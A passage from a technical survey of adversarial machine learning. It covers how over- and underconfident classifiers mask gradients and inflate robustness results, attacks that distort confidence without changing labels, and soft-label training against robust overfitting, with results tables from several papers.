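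They traced the overconfidence to gradient normalisation, which rescales the gradient of the weights to a fixed length before every update. With gradient clipping, which only shortens gradients above a threshold, the same method averaged 97.2% confidence. Adding normalisation to standard training raised average confidence from 97.1% to 99.96%, so normalisation can cause the problem without any adversarial training. This may be because normalisation enlarges the small gradient that a batch normally produces once the network classifies it correctly, so the batch continues to push confidence towards 100%.

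Normalisation had a similar effect on a method that trains against PGD in the space of word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the network. With normalisation, accuracy under TextFooler was 58.0% before recalibration and 17.7% after it. Without normalisation, recalibration made almost no difference (19.92% before and 19.90% after), which is good evidence that recalibration doesn't simply strengthen every attack. For ASCC, another training method, the recalibrated figures are identical with and without normalisation, including the standard deviations. Two separately trained sets of classifiers are unlikely to match exactly, so one row may be a copying error.

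The illusory gain in robustness varies between datasets. On AG News, which has four topics, the overconfident copy raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 84.8%. On a set of tweets labelled with six emotions, accuracy rose only from 5.8% to 16.6%.

Raina and colleagues also propose a defence that resembles defensive distillation without the first network. They train the classifier at a temperature of 200 and run it at temperature 1. After recalibration, this defence raised accuracy from 18.8% to 26.8% under TextFooler and from 21.1% to 35.2% under DeepWordBug, and lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by about one point. They consider the gain real. It at least remained after recalibration, a check the other classifiers failed, though an attack designed for this defence would be a harder test.

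### Why underconfidence is harder to undo

The underconfident copy gained less apparent robustness from its extreme confidence, but ordinary recalibration did not remove the gain. After recalibration, its accuracy under the PWWS attack rose slightly, from 25.2% to 27.6%. Only the optimised temperature brought its accuracy back close to the original model's.

Raina and colleagues suggest that the right temperature is harder to find for an underconfident classifier because it must lie between 0 and 1, whereas an overconfident classifier's can be any number above 1. The size of the gradient offers a more specific explanation. An average confidence of 50.00007% corresponds to a margin of about 0.000003, so the attacker needs a temperature of roughly one millionth to restore a normal margin. But at a temperature of 1, the loss barely changes with temperature. With Raina and colleagues' learning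 rate of 0.01 and limit of 5,000 steps, plain gradient descent on the average loss would move the temperature by less than 0.0001. Their measurements fit this explanation, since average confidence was still 50.00004% after recalibration.

The optimised method uses a gradient-free search, so it doesn't get stuck in this way. It also aims to minimise accuracy under attack instead of log loss. The experiment changed the search and the goal together, so it doesn't show which mattered more. A gradient-free search for the lowest log loss might have worked too. It would need far less computation, because it doesn't run an attack at every temperature, and would be harder to detect. Raina and colleagues point out that optimising the temperature against an online service requires sending it many similar queries, while recalibration only requires predictions on ordinary texts.

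Underconfidence causes a different problem for PGD on images. At a very high temperature, all the wrong classes have nearly the same probability, so the gradient weights them almost equally. The attack then raises the average logit of the wrong classes instead of concentrating on the closest rival. With two classes there is only one rival, so temperature doesn't change the sign of any pixel's gradient, except through rounding.

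### Gradient masking without extreme confidence

Some defences that deliberately lower confidence have also given inflated robustness results. Label smoothing trains the network on soft labels that move a little probability from the true class to the others, and logit squeezing adds a penalty for large logits. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) cites several analyses which found that logit squeezing and the related method of logit pairing lead testers to overestimate robustness. One of those analyses, from 2021, examines gradient masking in label smoothing. Small logits don't make the gradient round to zero, so the masking must have another cause, possibly a rugged loss surface on which the direction that raises the loss changes from one attack step to the next.

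Li and colleagues found such a surface in some networks trained with TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training. TRADES minimises the log loss on unaltered images plus a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on an image and on its perturbed version. A number called beta sets the weight of the penalty. They trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-100 with a beta of 3, and the outcome depended on the random seed:

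| Accuracy | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| PGD-10 | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| APGD, cross-entropy loss | 23.9% | 19.2% |
| APGD, DLR loss | 21.3% | 18.9% |
| Square Attack | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack | 20.3% | 10.4% |

The unstable network scores higher than the regular one on the usual PGD-10 test, but it is only about half as robust under AutoAttack. Square Attack lowered accuracy more than any of the gradient attacks did, which Li and colleagues treat as the main sign of gradient masking. They called a run unstable if its accuracy was at least eight percentage points higher under PGD-10 than under Square Attack. Seven of ten runs with these settings met this criterion.

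How often TRADES runs are unstable depends heavily on the settings. On CIFAR-100, all the runs with a beta of 1 were unstable, compared with at most one in ten with a beta of 6. On CIFAR-10, only one run in 18 was unstable across the three values of beta. These results are a reason to check TRADES networks, especially those trained with a low beta on many classes, but they don't discredit the method as a whole.

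How researchers choose which version of a network to keep can make the problem worse. Li and colleagues, like many others, tested the network with PGD-10 after every pass through the training data and kept the version with the highest accuracy. If masking appears during only part of training, this rule tends to select a version from that period.

To detect masking, Li and colleagues used the gradient at the attack's final point to estimate how much further the loss could rise within the budget. A high value means the attack has not converged. When the value passed a threshold, they added random noise to the images in the next ten batches. With this correction, networks trained from seeds that had previously produced unstable ones reached 20.0% accuracy under AutoAttack instead of 12.9%. The measure would miss the rounding problem, though, because if the gradient is exactly zero, the value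 is also zero, as if the attack had converged perfectly.

### Checks for masked gradients

Before running a new attack, an evaluator can quickly measure the share of gradient entries that are exactly zero and the network's average confidence. If a large share of the entries are zero, PGD can't be working properly. Average confidence very close to 100%, or to the minimum for the number of classes, is a warning sign that PGD is failing but not proof, because a robust network can also be badly calibrated.

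The tester can then rescale the logits and repeat the attack. Croce and Hein divided them by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Divisors below 1 are also worth trying, in case the network is underconfident. Because rescaling leaves the predicted classes unchanged, the tester can check the resulting inputs on the original network and add any new errors to its total. Raina and colleagues recommend at least ordinary recalibration in every robustness test.

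Another option is a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, such as Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

The numerator of the DLR is the margin between the true class's logit and the largest other logit, and the denominator is the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. For a cat photograph with logits of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for frog, the DLR is $-(3-1)/(3-0) = -0.67$. Multiplying all the logits by 10 leaves the DLR unchanged, at $-20/30$, but reduces the log loss from 0.17 to about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. The DLR lies between −1 and 0 for a correct prediction and is positive for a wrong one.

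The DLR formula needs at least three classes. For two-class problems, the attacker can use the plain margin, whose gradient doesn't vanish at high confidence. In Croce and Hein's comparison across 43 networks, the plain margin was up to 21 points worse than the DLR on individual networks and never more than 5 points better.

A scale-free loss doesn't help much if the loss surface is rugged. On the unstable TRADES network, APGD with the DLR loss left accuracy at 18.9%, well above the 10.4% that remained after AutoAttack. Black-box attacks are useful here if they read the logits or only the predicted label. An attack that reads rounded probabilities can fail for the same reason as PGD, and the overconfident text classifier gained six points under BAE, a black-box attack.

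Transferring adversarial inputs from another network avoids using the target's gradients, but the attack may be too weak to show how vulnerable the target is. When Raina and colleagues transferred TextFooler's altered texts from the ordinary classifier to DDi-AT, DDi-AT's accuracy was 52.5%, compared with 18.4% under the recalibrated attack.

No single attack was reliable in Croce and Hein's evaluation. On the network where it did worst, the cross-entropy attack left accuracy 89 percentage points higher than the best attack did. The largest gap was 70 points for Square Attack and 59 for FAB. Targeted DLR did best by this measure, with a largest gap of less than 12 points.

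Finally, the tester can raise the perturbation budget until robust accuracy must be zero. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier gives that grey image only one label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. With a budget of 1, the attacker can replace any image with any other, and robust accuracy is zero for every classifier that uses more than one label. If accuracy under PGD levels off above these limits, the attack is missing adversarial inputs. Passing this check is weaker evidence that the attack works, because at such large budgets the random starting noise can cause errors even when the gradient is useless.

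## Attacks aimed at confidence instead of the label

A PGD attack that flips labels can leave a robust network better calibrated. In the earlier example of a robust network with 87% accuracy and 57.4% mean confidence, PGD could cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from at least 0.30 to almost zero. An attacker who wants to harm calibration would do better to leave every predicted label unchanged and lower the mean confidence by ten points, which would keep accuracy at 87% and raise the ECE to at least 0.39.

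A confidence attack alters a classifier's confidence but keeps the predicted class. It leaves accuracy unchanged, so an operator who monitors only accuracy won't notice it.

### Four directions of attack

Emde and colleagues write a family of confidence attacks as one constrained objective:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon,\;\, F(x+\delta) = F(x)} \; \eta \, L\bigl(f(x+\delta),\, \omega\bigr)$$

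Here $f$ gives the class probabilities, $F$ is the predicted class and $L$ is the log loss. The attacker chooses $\omega$, which is either the true class or the predicted class, and $\eta$, which is $+1$ to raise the loss on that class or $-1$ to lower it. This gives four attacks:

| Attack | $\eta$ | $\omega$ | Confidence if right | Confidence if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence | $+1$ | predicted class | falls | falls |
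| Raise confidence | $-1$ | predicted class | rises | rises |
| Raise true-class loss | $+1$ | true class | falls | usually rises |
| Lower true-class loss | $-1$ | true class | rises | usually falls |

The last two attacks require the true label. The word "usually" is needed because, with more than two classes, lowering the true class's probability may raise that of a third class instead of the predicted one.

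In the linear classifier from earlier, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 per feature can move the margin by up to 2.5 in either direction. For the image with a margin of 1, the attacker can raise the confidence from 73% to 97%, or lower it to just above 50% without changing the label. If the margin is 3, the confidence is 95% and no allowed perturbation changes the label. Ordinary PGD then lowers the confidence to 62%, as would an attack designed to lower confidence.

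Any successful label attack on a correctly classified image can also be turned into a confidence attack. As the attacker gradually increases the perturbation from zero, the prediction must cross the decision boundary, where no class has more than 50%. Just before that point, the label is still correct and the confidence is at most slightly above 50%.

### Reversing the ranking

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, introduced this kind of attack. Their target is a system that acts on its most confident predictions and rejects the rest, such as a lender that approves the applicants its model is surest will repay. The attack lowers confidence in right predictions and raises it in wrong ones:

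1. The attacker computes, once, how the confidence changes with each colour value.
2. Every value moves by the full budget, in the direction that lowers the confidence if the prediction is right and raises it if the prediction is wrong.
3. If the label changes, the attacker halves the step and tries again, up to 15 times.
4. If the label still changes, the attacker leaves the image unaltered.

The damage shows in the risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate among accepted predictions against the share accepted. The area under this curve (AURC) is the average of that error rate over all shares, and lower is better. For a given accuracy, AURC is worst when the network is more confident in every error than in any correct prediction. If the network is wrong on a share $e$ of images, the error rate is then 100% until the share accepted reaches $e$, and $e/c$ at any larger share $c$, so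 the worst possible AURC is $e(1 - \ln e)$.

Galil and El-Yaniv attacked two versions of EfficientNet-B0 on ImageNet with full access to the network. One had standard training. The other had AdvProp, a form of adversarial training meant to improve recognition of ordinary images. The last row applies the formula above to their accuracies of 77.7% and 76.6%:

| Budget (colour values from 0 to 1) | AURC, standard | AURC, AdvProp |
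|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.069 | 0.073 |
| 0.00005 | 0.081 | 0.079 |
| 0.0005 | 0.292 | 0.145 |
| 0.005 | 0.553 | 0.570 |
| Worst possible | 0.558 | 0.574 |

At the largest budget, the attack gave almost every wrong prediction higher confidence than almost every correct one. If a user accepted only the most confident 20% of predictions, nearly all of them would be wrong, even though overall accuracy had not changed.

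The largest of these budgets is about 1.3 of the 255 steps in a stored colour value, far below the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. The attacker can use less because changing how correct and incorrect predictions rank against each other doesn't require crossing a decision boundary. However, a budget of 0.0005 is an eighth of one step, so saving the image with whole-number colour values would erase the change. The result at that budget applies only to an attacker who can feed unrounded numbers to the network.

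Galil and El-Yaniv conclude that adversarial training gives no significant protection. Their results at the largest attack budget support this, but at a budget of 0.0005, the AURC rose by 0.07 for the AdvProp network and 0.22 for the standard one. AdvProp is also poorly representative of the networks on RobustBench, which are trained for robustness.

The attack also works without access to the network's internals. The attacker computes the perturbation on ten ResNet-50 networks and needs only the labels that the target outputs. With a budget of 0.005, this raised the standard EfficientNet's AURC to 0.185. The attacker still needs to know which predictions are wrong, and Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge that true labels may be hard to get in a large-scale attack. Predictions from another accurate model could be used instead.

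### Black-box and PGD versions

In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) used both Square Attack and PGD to build confidence attacks. An underconfidence attack shrinks the gap between the predicted class and the next most likely class, while an overconfidence attack pushes confidence in the predicted class towards 100%. A maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence in correct predictions and raises it in wrong ones, like Galil and El-Yaniv's attack. A random confidence attack sets a random target confidence for each image, which makes the scores meaningless but less conspicuous.

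The Square Attack versions had these effects on a ResNet-50 with 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100:

| Attack | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 0.05 |
| Underconfidence | 46.5% | 0.54 |
| Overconfidence | 99.6% | 0.12 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 50.2% | 0.61 |
| Random confidence | 51.4% | 0.56 |

The overconfidence attack does little harm here because the network is usually right. Overconfidence can't add much more to the ECE than the share of images the network gets wrong, which is 11.9%. The same attack reduced the ECE from 0.14 to 0.08 on a vision transformer that was underconfident on Caltech-101, a set of object photographs.

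Obadinma and colleagues also prove that, for a network with $K$ classes and accuracy $q$, an attack that keeps every label can't raise the ECE above $1 - q/K$. The attacker would reach this limit by giving every wrong prediction 100% confidence, which contributes $1 - q$, and every right one the minimum of $1/K$, which contributes $q(1 - 1/K)$. For a ten-class network with 95% accuracy, the limit is 0.905. The label attack in the earlier example, which leaves every prediction wrong with 95% confidence, produces a higher ECE of 0.95, so label attacks can still harm calibration more in undefended networks.

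For the CIFAR-100 network, the ECE limit is 0.99, but the attack reached only 0.61. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the limited number of attack steps. The underconfidence objective probably contributes too, because it is satisfied once the predicted class ties with one other class. That can leave both near 50% confidence, whereas reaching 1% would require all 100 classes to tie. If every correct prediction had 50% confidence and every wrong one had 100%, the ECE would be 0.56, close to the measured value.

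Lowering confidence takes fewer queries than raising it. For images with about 90% confidence, the attack needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower confidence by ten percentage points and 36.5 to raise it by ten. At 80% confidence, the averages were 6.5 and 9.8. The softmax function may explain the difference. With two classes, going from 90% to 80% changes the logit margin by 0.8, while going from 90% to 99% changes it by 2.4. Going from 80% to 70% changes it by 0.5, and going from 80% to 90% changes it by 0.8.

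Having to keep the label is a particular problem for PGD. In Obadinma and colleagues' outline of their attacks, the attacker accepts a change only if it improves the objective and leaves the label alone. After a rejected change, Square Attack can try another random square. PGD would compute the same gradient at the same point and repeat the same step, so it gets stuck unless it also shortens the step. In the linear example, suppose that each step lowers the margin by 0.75. From a margin of 1, the first step leaves 0.25, or 56% confidence, and the second would flip the label. A fixed-step attack therefore ends at 56%, although shorter steps could have brought the confidence arbitrarily close to 50%.

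Existing detectors of adversarial images are also less reliable against confidence attacks. On CIFAR-100, the detector SpectralDefense separated ordinary PGD images from unaltered ones perfectly, with an area under the curve of 100%. For the maximum miscalibration version of PGD, the area under the curve fell to 64.8% (chance is 50%).

### Standard and adversarial training under the four attacks

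Emde and colleagues ran all four attacks on networks with standard and adversarial training, using up to 100 steps of PGD. They measured ECE with equal-count bins. The CIFAR-10 networks are 18-layer ResNets attacked with a budget of 8/255, and the ImageNet networks are 50-layer ResNets attacked with 2/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, adversarial | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, adversarial |
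|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 20.7% | 3.7% | 9.0% |
| Lower confidence | 11.9% | 25.6% | 25.2% | 13.5% |
| Raise confidence | 5.2% | 11.9% | 23.7% | 0.9% |
| Raise true-class loss | 18.8% | 23.5% | 47.2% | 11.6% |
| Lower true-class loss | 2.5% | 21.8% | 1.1% | 7.4% |

Adversarial training gave substantial protection on ImageNet. The worst attack raised the standard network's error from 3.7% to 47.2%, but the adversarially trained network's only from 9.0% to 13.5%. With a budget of 3/255, the highest errors were 46.9% for the standard network and 14.3% for the adversarially trained one.

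The attack that raises confidence brought the standard ImageNet network's calibration error close to the maximum that overconfidence can cause. Galil and El-Yaniv measured 76.0% accuracy for the same kind of public ResNet-50, so 100% confidence in every prediction would give a calibration error of 24.0%. The attack produced an error of 23.7% at both budgets.

One value for the standard ImageNet network is suspicious. Lowering the true-class loss gave a calibration error of 1.06% at 2/255 but 10.62% at 3/255, while the results of the other three attacks changed by less than three points between these budgets. The matching digits suggest a misplaced decimal point, but an error of about 10% would also make sense. If the attack pushed confidence to nearly 100% on correct predictions but only to about 45% on the quarter of images the network got wrong, the ECE would be about 11%. Confidence would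 then separate right predictions from wrong ones very well, despite the higher calibration error.

In the CIFAR-10 columns, the adversarially trained network's highest calibration error under attack (25.6%) exceeds the standard network's (18.8%). This may not mean that adversarial training makes calibration worse, because the attack on the standard network was probably too weak. PGD with a budget of 8/255 usually makes a standard CIFAR-10 network misclassify nearly every image. By the boundary argument above, an attacker could lower its confidence to about 50% on nearly every correctly classified image without changing a label. At 95% accuracy, that would give an ECE above 40%, but the measured value is 11.9%.

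The stopping rule may be responsible. Emde and colleagues end the attack on an image as soon as a step would change its label, whereas Galil and El-Yaniv shorten the step. On a standard network, an early step can be enough to change the label, so the attack ends with the confidence almost unchanged. This affects robust networks less because their outputs change less with each step.

Without an attack, the trained CIFAR-10 network is clearly worse calibrated, with an error of 20.7% against 3.1%. The "raise confidence" row also shows that the trained network was underconfident. Raising its confidence without changing any labels reduced the error to 11.9%, whereas this would have increased the error if its confidence had already been too high in every bin. On ImageNet, the attack reduced the error from 9.0% to 0.9%, leaving the network almost perfectly calibrated. At 3/255 the error was 3.4%,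 probably because the attack had raised the confidence too far.

Lowering the true-class loss did not help the trained CIFAR-10 network in the same way, even though this attack also raises confidence in correct predictions. The two attacks differ only on images the network misclassifies. Raising confidence on those images too can put confident errors in the same bins as underconfident correct predictions, so that they offset each other, whereas lowering it moves the errors to separate bins, where they offset nothing. Part of the improvement from 20.7% to 11.9% may therefore come from errors that became more confident, which does not benefit a user.

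The CIFAR-10 network was trained against attacks with a budget of 3/255 but tested with a budget of 8/255, so its results may not apply to networks trained at 8/255.

### A narrower range around the wrong value

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, drop the requirement to keep the predicted label and consider an attacker who doesn't know the true labels. Such an attacker can raise or lower confidence on every input. Underconfidence attacks make a system less available, for example by forcing doctors in a hospital to check many more cases. Overconfidence attacks make the system accept inputs that someone should have checked.

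The paper implements only the overconfidence attack. The attack's simplest version pushes the prediction towards the class the model already predicts. An older method pushes it towards the wrong class with the highest probability. This needs larger perturbations because uncertainty rises until the label flips and then falls, as it did for the linear classifier under PGD.

In a follow-up, *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) argue that defending against label attacks also protects uncertainty estimates. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally probable. The "uncertainty span" of an image is the range of entropies that an attacker can produce within the budget. For the linear classifier with a margin of 1, a budget of 0.5 gives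 a span from 0.13, where the confidence is 97%, to 0.69, where the classes tie. The span covers random, overconfidence and underconfidence attacks, since each moves the entropy to some point within it.

"On the Robustness of Adversarially Trained Models against Uncertainty Attacks" argues theoretically that adversarial training makes a network's predictions less confident than the true probabilities warrant and narrows the range of uncertainty values an attacker can produce. It also tests networks from RobustBench on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and concludes that ordinary adversarial training gives more trustworthy uncertainty estimates under attack without a special defence.

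The ImageNet results of Emde and colleagues support the claim about the span. If the adversarially trained network was underconfident in every bin, the attack that lowers confidence reduced its mean confidence by about 4.5 points. If the standard network was also underconfident in every bin when attacked, its mean confidence fell by more than 20 points. But a narrow span doesn't ensure good calibration, because the whole range may be too high or too low. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a calibration error of at least 11.9% under every attack, and more than 20% with no attack.

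Obadinma and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran the maximum miscalibration attack against several defences on CIFAR-100:

| Network or defence | Accuracy | ECE before attack | ECE after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no defence | 88.1% | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 79.0% | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Training on confidence attacks | 84.2% | 0.05 | 0.50 |
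| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| RobustBench network from 2020 | 69.0% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| RobustBench network from 2021 | 62.2% | 0.19 | 0.21 |

The 2021 RobustBench network's ECE hardly changed under attack, but it was already high before the attack. The RobustBench networks use a wider architecture than the ResNet-50, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their training.

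Training on confidence attacks protected the ResNet-50 less than ordinary adversarial training did, here and on the two other datasets that Obadinma and colleagues tested. One possible reason is that these training images stop short of the decision boundary, so they do less to make the network stable. Training on confidence attacks did reduce accuracy less on CIFAR-100.

Compression scaling had the lowest ECE after the attack among the ResNet-50 defences in the table. It maps low confidences in the finished network's outputs into a narrower, higher range. It assumes that an accurate classifier should normally be confident, so a low score probably results from an attack. That assumption fails if the attacker also flips labels, because the defence would then raise confidence in the new errors. The mapping also preserves the order of confidences within each bin, so it can't correct a ranking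 that the attacker has reversed there.

### What robust accuracy leaves out

A network can have perfect robust accuracy and still become poorly calibrated under attack. Suppose a two-class network gets every image right with a margin of 3, and the attacker can lower the margin by at most 2.5. No attack can cause an error, so robust accuracy is 100%. But an attack can lower confidence from 95% to 62%, which raises the ECE from 0.05 to 0.38. If a hospital accepts diagnoses above 90% confidence and sends the rest to a doctor, the attacker could force a doctor to review every scan.

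Tests of robust accuracy also skip images that the network misclassifies without an attack, since those already count as failures. An attacker can still raise the network's confidence in the wrong label. Suppose a hospital has a doctor check low-confidence diagnoses, and the network gives a wrong diagnosis with 62% confidence. An attacker who moves the margin from −0.5 to −3 raises the confidence to 95%, so the hospital accepts the wrong diagnosis without a check, and robust accuracy doesn't change.

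A tester can find both problems by running one attack that lowers confidence and another that raises it on all test images, including the misclassified ones. Each attack should shorten its step whenever a full step would change the label. By the boundary argument, if a label attack can flip a correctly classified image, the confidence-lowering attack should bring confidence on that image down to about 50% or less within the same budget. If it doesn't, the confidence-lowering attack is too weak.

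Operators can also monitor calibration, but Emde and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this monitoring. A sudden rise in calibration error may lead the operator to withdraw the model for investigation, which may be the attacker's only goal.

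## Robust overfitting and training with soft labels

How long a network trains also affects its calibration under attack. After enough training against PGD, its accuracy on attacked training images approaches 100% while its accuracy on attacked test images falls. Researchers call this robust overfitting. The network also grows more confident on attacked test images as it becomes less accurate on them. To prevent this, several methods train the network on soft labels, which give some probability to classes other than the annotated one.

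### Confidence late in training

Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Soften to Defend*, trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They made 200 passes through the training data and cut the learning rate to a tenth after passes 100 and 150. Until the first cut, robust accuracy rose almost equally on training and test images. After it, the two diverged. The table compares the version with the best robust accuracy with the one at the end of training:

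| Ordinary adversarial training | Best version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unaltered images | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy, PGD-20 | 50.7% | 41.4% |
| Accuracy, AutoAttack | 47.7% | 40.2% |
| ECE, PGD-10 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| ECE, Square Attack | 0.07 | 0.39 |

Tests on unaltered images alone would not reveal the problem. Accuracy on these images rose slightly, and Yu and colleagues found that the adversarially trained network was better calibrated on them than a standard one.

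The rise in ECE under attack has two parts. If the network was overconfident in every bin, adding its ECE to its PGD-20 accuracy gives an approximate mean confidence of 69% for the best version and 84% for the final one. Roughly 9 points of the increase in ECE then come from lower accuracy and 16 from higher confidence. (This assumes the ordinary ECE. The paper's formula has a free exponent.)

Log loss can explain the higher confidence because it pushes confidence towards accuracy on the training images. When accuracy on attacked training images nears 100%, so does confidence, although the network gets fewer than half of the attacked test images right. Engineers can avoid most of the damage by early stopping, which keeps the version with the best robust accuracy on held-out images, but even that version had an ECE of 0.18 under PGD.

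### Whether the labels are to blame

A one-hot label assigns 100% probability to the annotated class and none to the others. Yu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both argue that such labels are too certain for attacked images, because PGD changes the image but adversarial training reuses the original label. In their view, if the attack has moved a photograph of a cat some way towards the dog class, "100% cat" is a noisy label. The network can fit it only by memorising that image, which doesn't help it classify new ones.

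Yu and colleagues support this by comparing adversarial training with training on mislabelled data. In standard training with correct labels, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights shrinks towards zero. When many labels are wrong, the gradient grows late in training, as the network starts to memorise them. They saw the same growth in adversarial training, starting when robust overfitting began. Neither small perturbation budgets nor strong random noise caused overfitting.

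This is suggestive, but other remedies work without softening labels. Adversarial weight perturbation, for example, trains a network to tolerate small changes to its own weights. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, the network's accuracy under AutoAttack fell by only 0.7 percentage points between the best and final checkpoints, from 50.6% to 49.9%. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which 500,000 extra training images eliminated robust overfitting. One-hot labels therefore look like one of several things that make memorisation easy.

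Calling the labels noisy is a little odd, since researchers choose the perturbation budget so that the true class stays the same. A person would still be certain that an attacked photograph of a cat shows a cat. The soft label describes what a network can usefully learn from the attacked image, which may be less than what the image shows.

### Five targets for one image

The soft labels in these methods all have the form

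$$\tilde{y} = (1-s)\,y + s\,q$$

where $y$ is the one-hot label, $q$ is a probability distribution over the $K$ classes, and $s$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Ordinary label smoothing uses a uniform $q$ and the same $s$ for every image. The other methods differ in how they choose $s$ and $q$.

Qin and colleagues keep the uniform $q$ but soften the labels of easily attacked images more. They sort the training images into ten equal groups by vulnerability, as in their study of test images. Each group $r$ has its own target $p_r$ for the true class, which they update after every pass through the data:

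$$p_r \leftarrow p_r - \eta\,(\text{conf}_r - \text{acc}_r), \qquad s_r = (1 - p_r)\,\frac{K}{K-1}$$

Here $\text{conf}_r$ and $\text{acc}_r$ are the mean confidence and accuracy on validation images that are about as easy to attack, and $\eta$ is a step size. If a group has 90% confidence and 70% accuracy, a step size of 0.1 lowers its target by two percentage points. The method uses the attack only to rank the images and trains the network only on unaltered ones, so it isn't adversarial training.

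Wu and colleagues call their method annealing self-distillation rectification. They take $q$ from a second copy of the network, whose weights are a running average of the weights during training. The copy classifies the unaltered image, with its logits $z$ divided by a temperature $\tau$:

$$q = \text{softmax}(z/\tau), \qquad s = \lambda - (q_{\max} - q_y)$$

The bracket is zero if the copy is right and otherwise lowers $s$ by enough to keep the true class ranked first. On CIFAR-10, $\lambda$ rises from 0.7 to 0.95 during training because the copy becomes more reliable, and $\tau$ falls from 2.5 to 2.

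Yu and colleagues average past predictions instead of past weights. Their $q$ after training step $t$ is

$$q_t = \mu\, q_{t-1} + (1-\mu)\bigl[w f(x) + (1-w) f(x')\bigr]$$

where $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ are the network's current probabilities for the unaltered and the attacked image, and $\mu$ and $w$ are fixed weights. The softening weight $s$ is also fixed.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, use a uniform $q$ again, but $s$ grows with the size of the perturbation $\delta$:

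$$s = 1 - \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

They set $\rho$ to 10. Half of every batch consists of unaltered images with one-hot labels, so the network still learns the classes.

Take the cat photograph from earlier, with three classes and logits of 3, 1 and 0. Assume that label smoothing uses $s = 0.2$, that the image belongs to a group whose true-class target has fallen to 80%, and that the averaged copy produces the same logits late in training. For the past predictions, assume an average of 60%, 30% and 10%, with $s = 0.2$. The targets are then:

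| Target | Cat | Dog | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot label | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Label smoothing | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Qin and colleagues | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Wu and colleagues | 64.7% | 22.0% | 13.3% |
| Yu and colleagues | 92% | 6% | 2% |
| Stutz and colleagues, a tenth of the budget | 56.6% | 21.7% | 21.7% |
| Stutz and colleagues, half the budget | 33.4% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

If an image of a cat looks more like a dog than a frog, the targets from the averaged copy and from past predictions assign more probability to dog than to frog, while the other targets assign the same probability to every wrong class.

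These two methods also soften labels to very different degrees. If the past predictions for an image were all certain and correct, the target of Yu and colleagues returns to 100%, at least at the usual softmax temperature of 1. The copy's temperature of 2 flattens every prediction, and the network then trains on the flattened version. If a ten-class network reproduced its targets exactly, gave the same output for unaltered and attacked images, and agreed with its averaged copy, its confidence in the true class would settle at only about 18% with the late settings of $\lambda$ and $\tau$. Real networks should stay above that, because the copy is given unaltered images, on which networks are more confident. Still, the calculation suggests that this method is more likely to leave a network underconfident than overconfident.

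### What softer targets achieved

Softer targets clearly reduce robust overfitting. For 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10, the two papers on adversarial training report these accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Training target | Reported by | Best version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | Wu and colleagues | 48.8% | 43.2% |
| Averaged copy | Wu and colleagues | 50.4% | 47.2% |
| One-hot | Yu and colleagues | 47.7% | 40.2% |
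| Label smoothing | Yu and colleagues | 48.4% | 44.6% |
| Past predictions | Yu and colleagues | 51.2% | 50.2% |

Past predictions added 10 points to the final version, and plain label smoothing gave 4.4 of those points. A good part of the benefit therefore comes from softness alone, without information about which classes resemble each other. But more softness isn't always better. In another experiment, raising $s$ from 0.2 to 0.8 lowered robust accuracy from 54.9% to 48.3% and accuracy on unaltered images from 83.5% to 69.1%. Soft labels can also produce false robustness through gradient masking, so the AutoAttack figures are better evidence than accuracy under PGD.

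There is less evidence on calibration. Wu and colleagues describe their labels as well calibrated, but they measure the entropy of the network's outputs, not its calibration error. Their network's outputs have higher entropy than those of an ordinary adversarially trained network, so it is less confident on average. Lower confidence improves calibration only where the ordinary network was overconfident.

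Yu and colleagues do report ECE:

| ECE | Best version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10, one-hot | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| PGD-10, past predictions | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Square Attack, one-hot | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Square Attack, past predictions | 0.20 | 0.22 |

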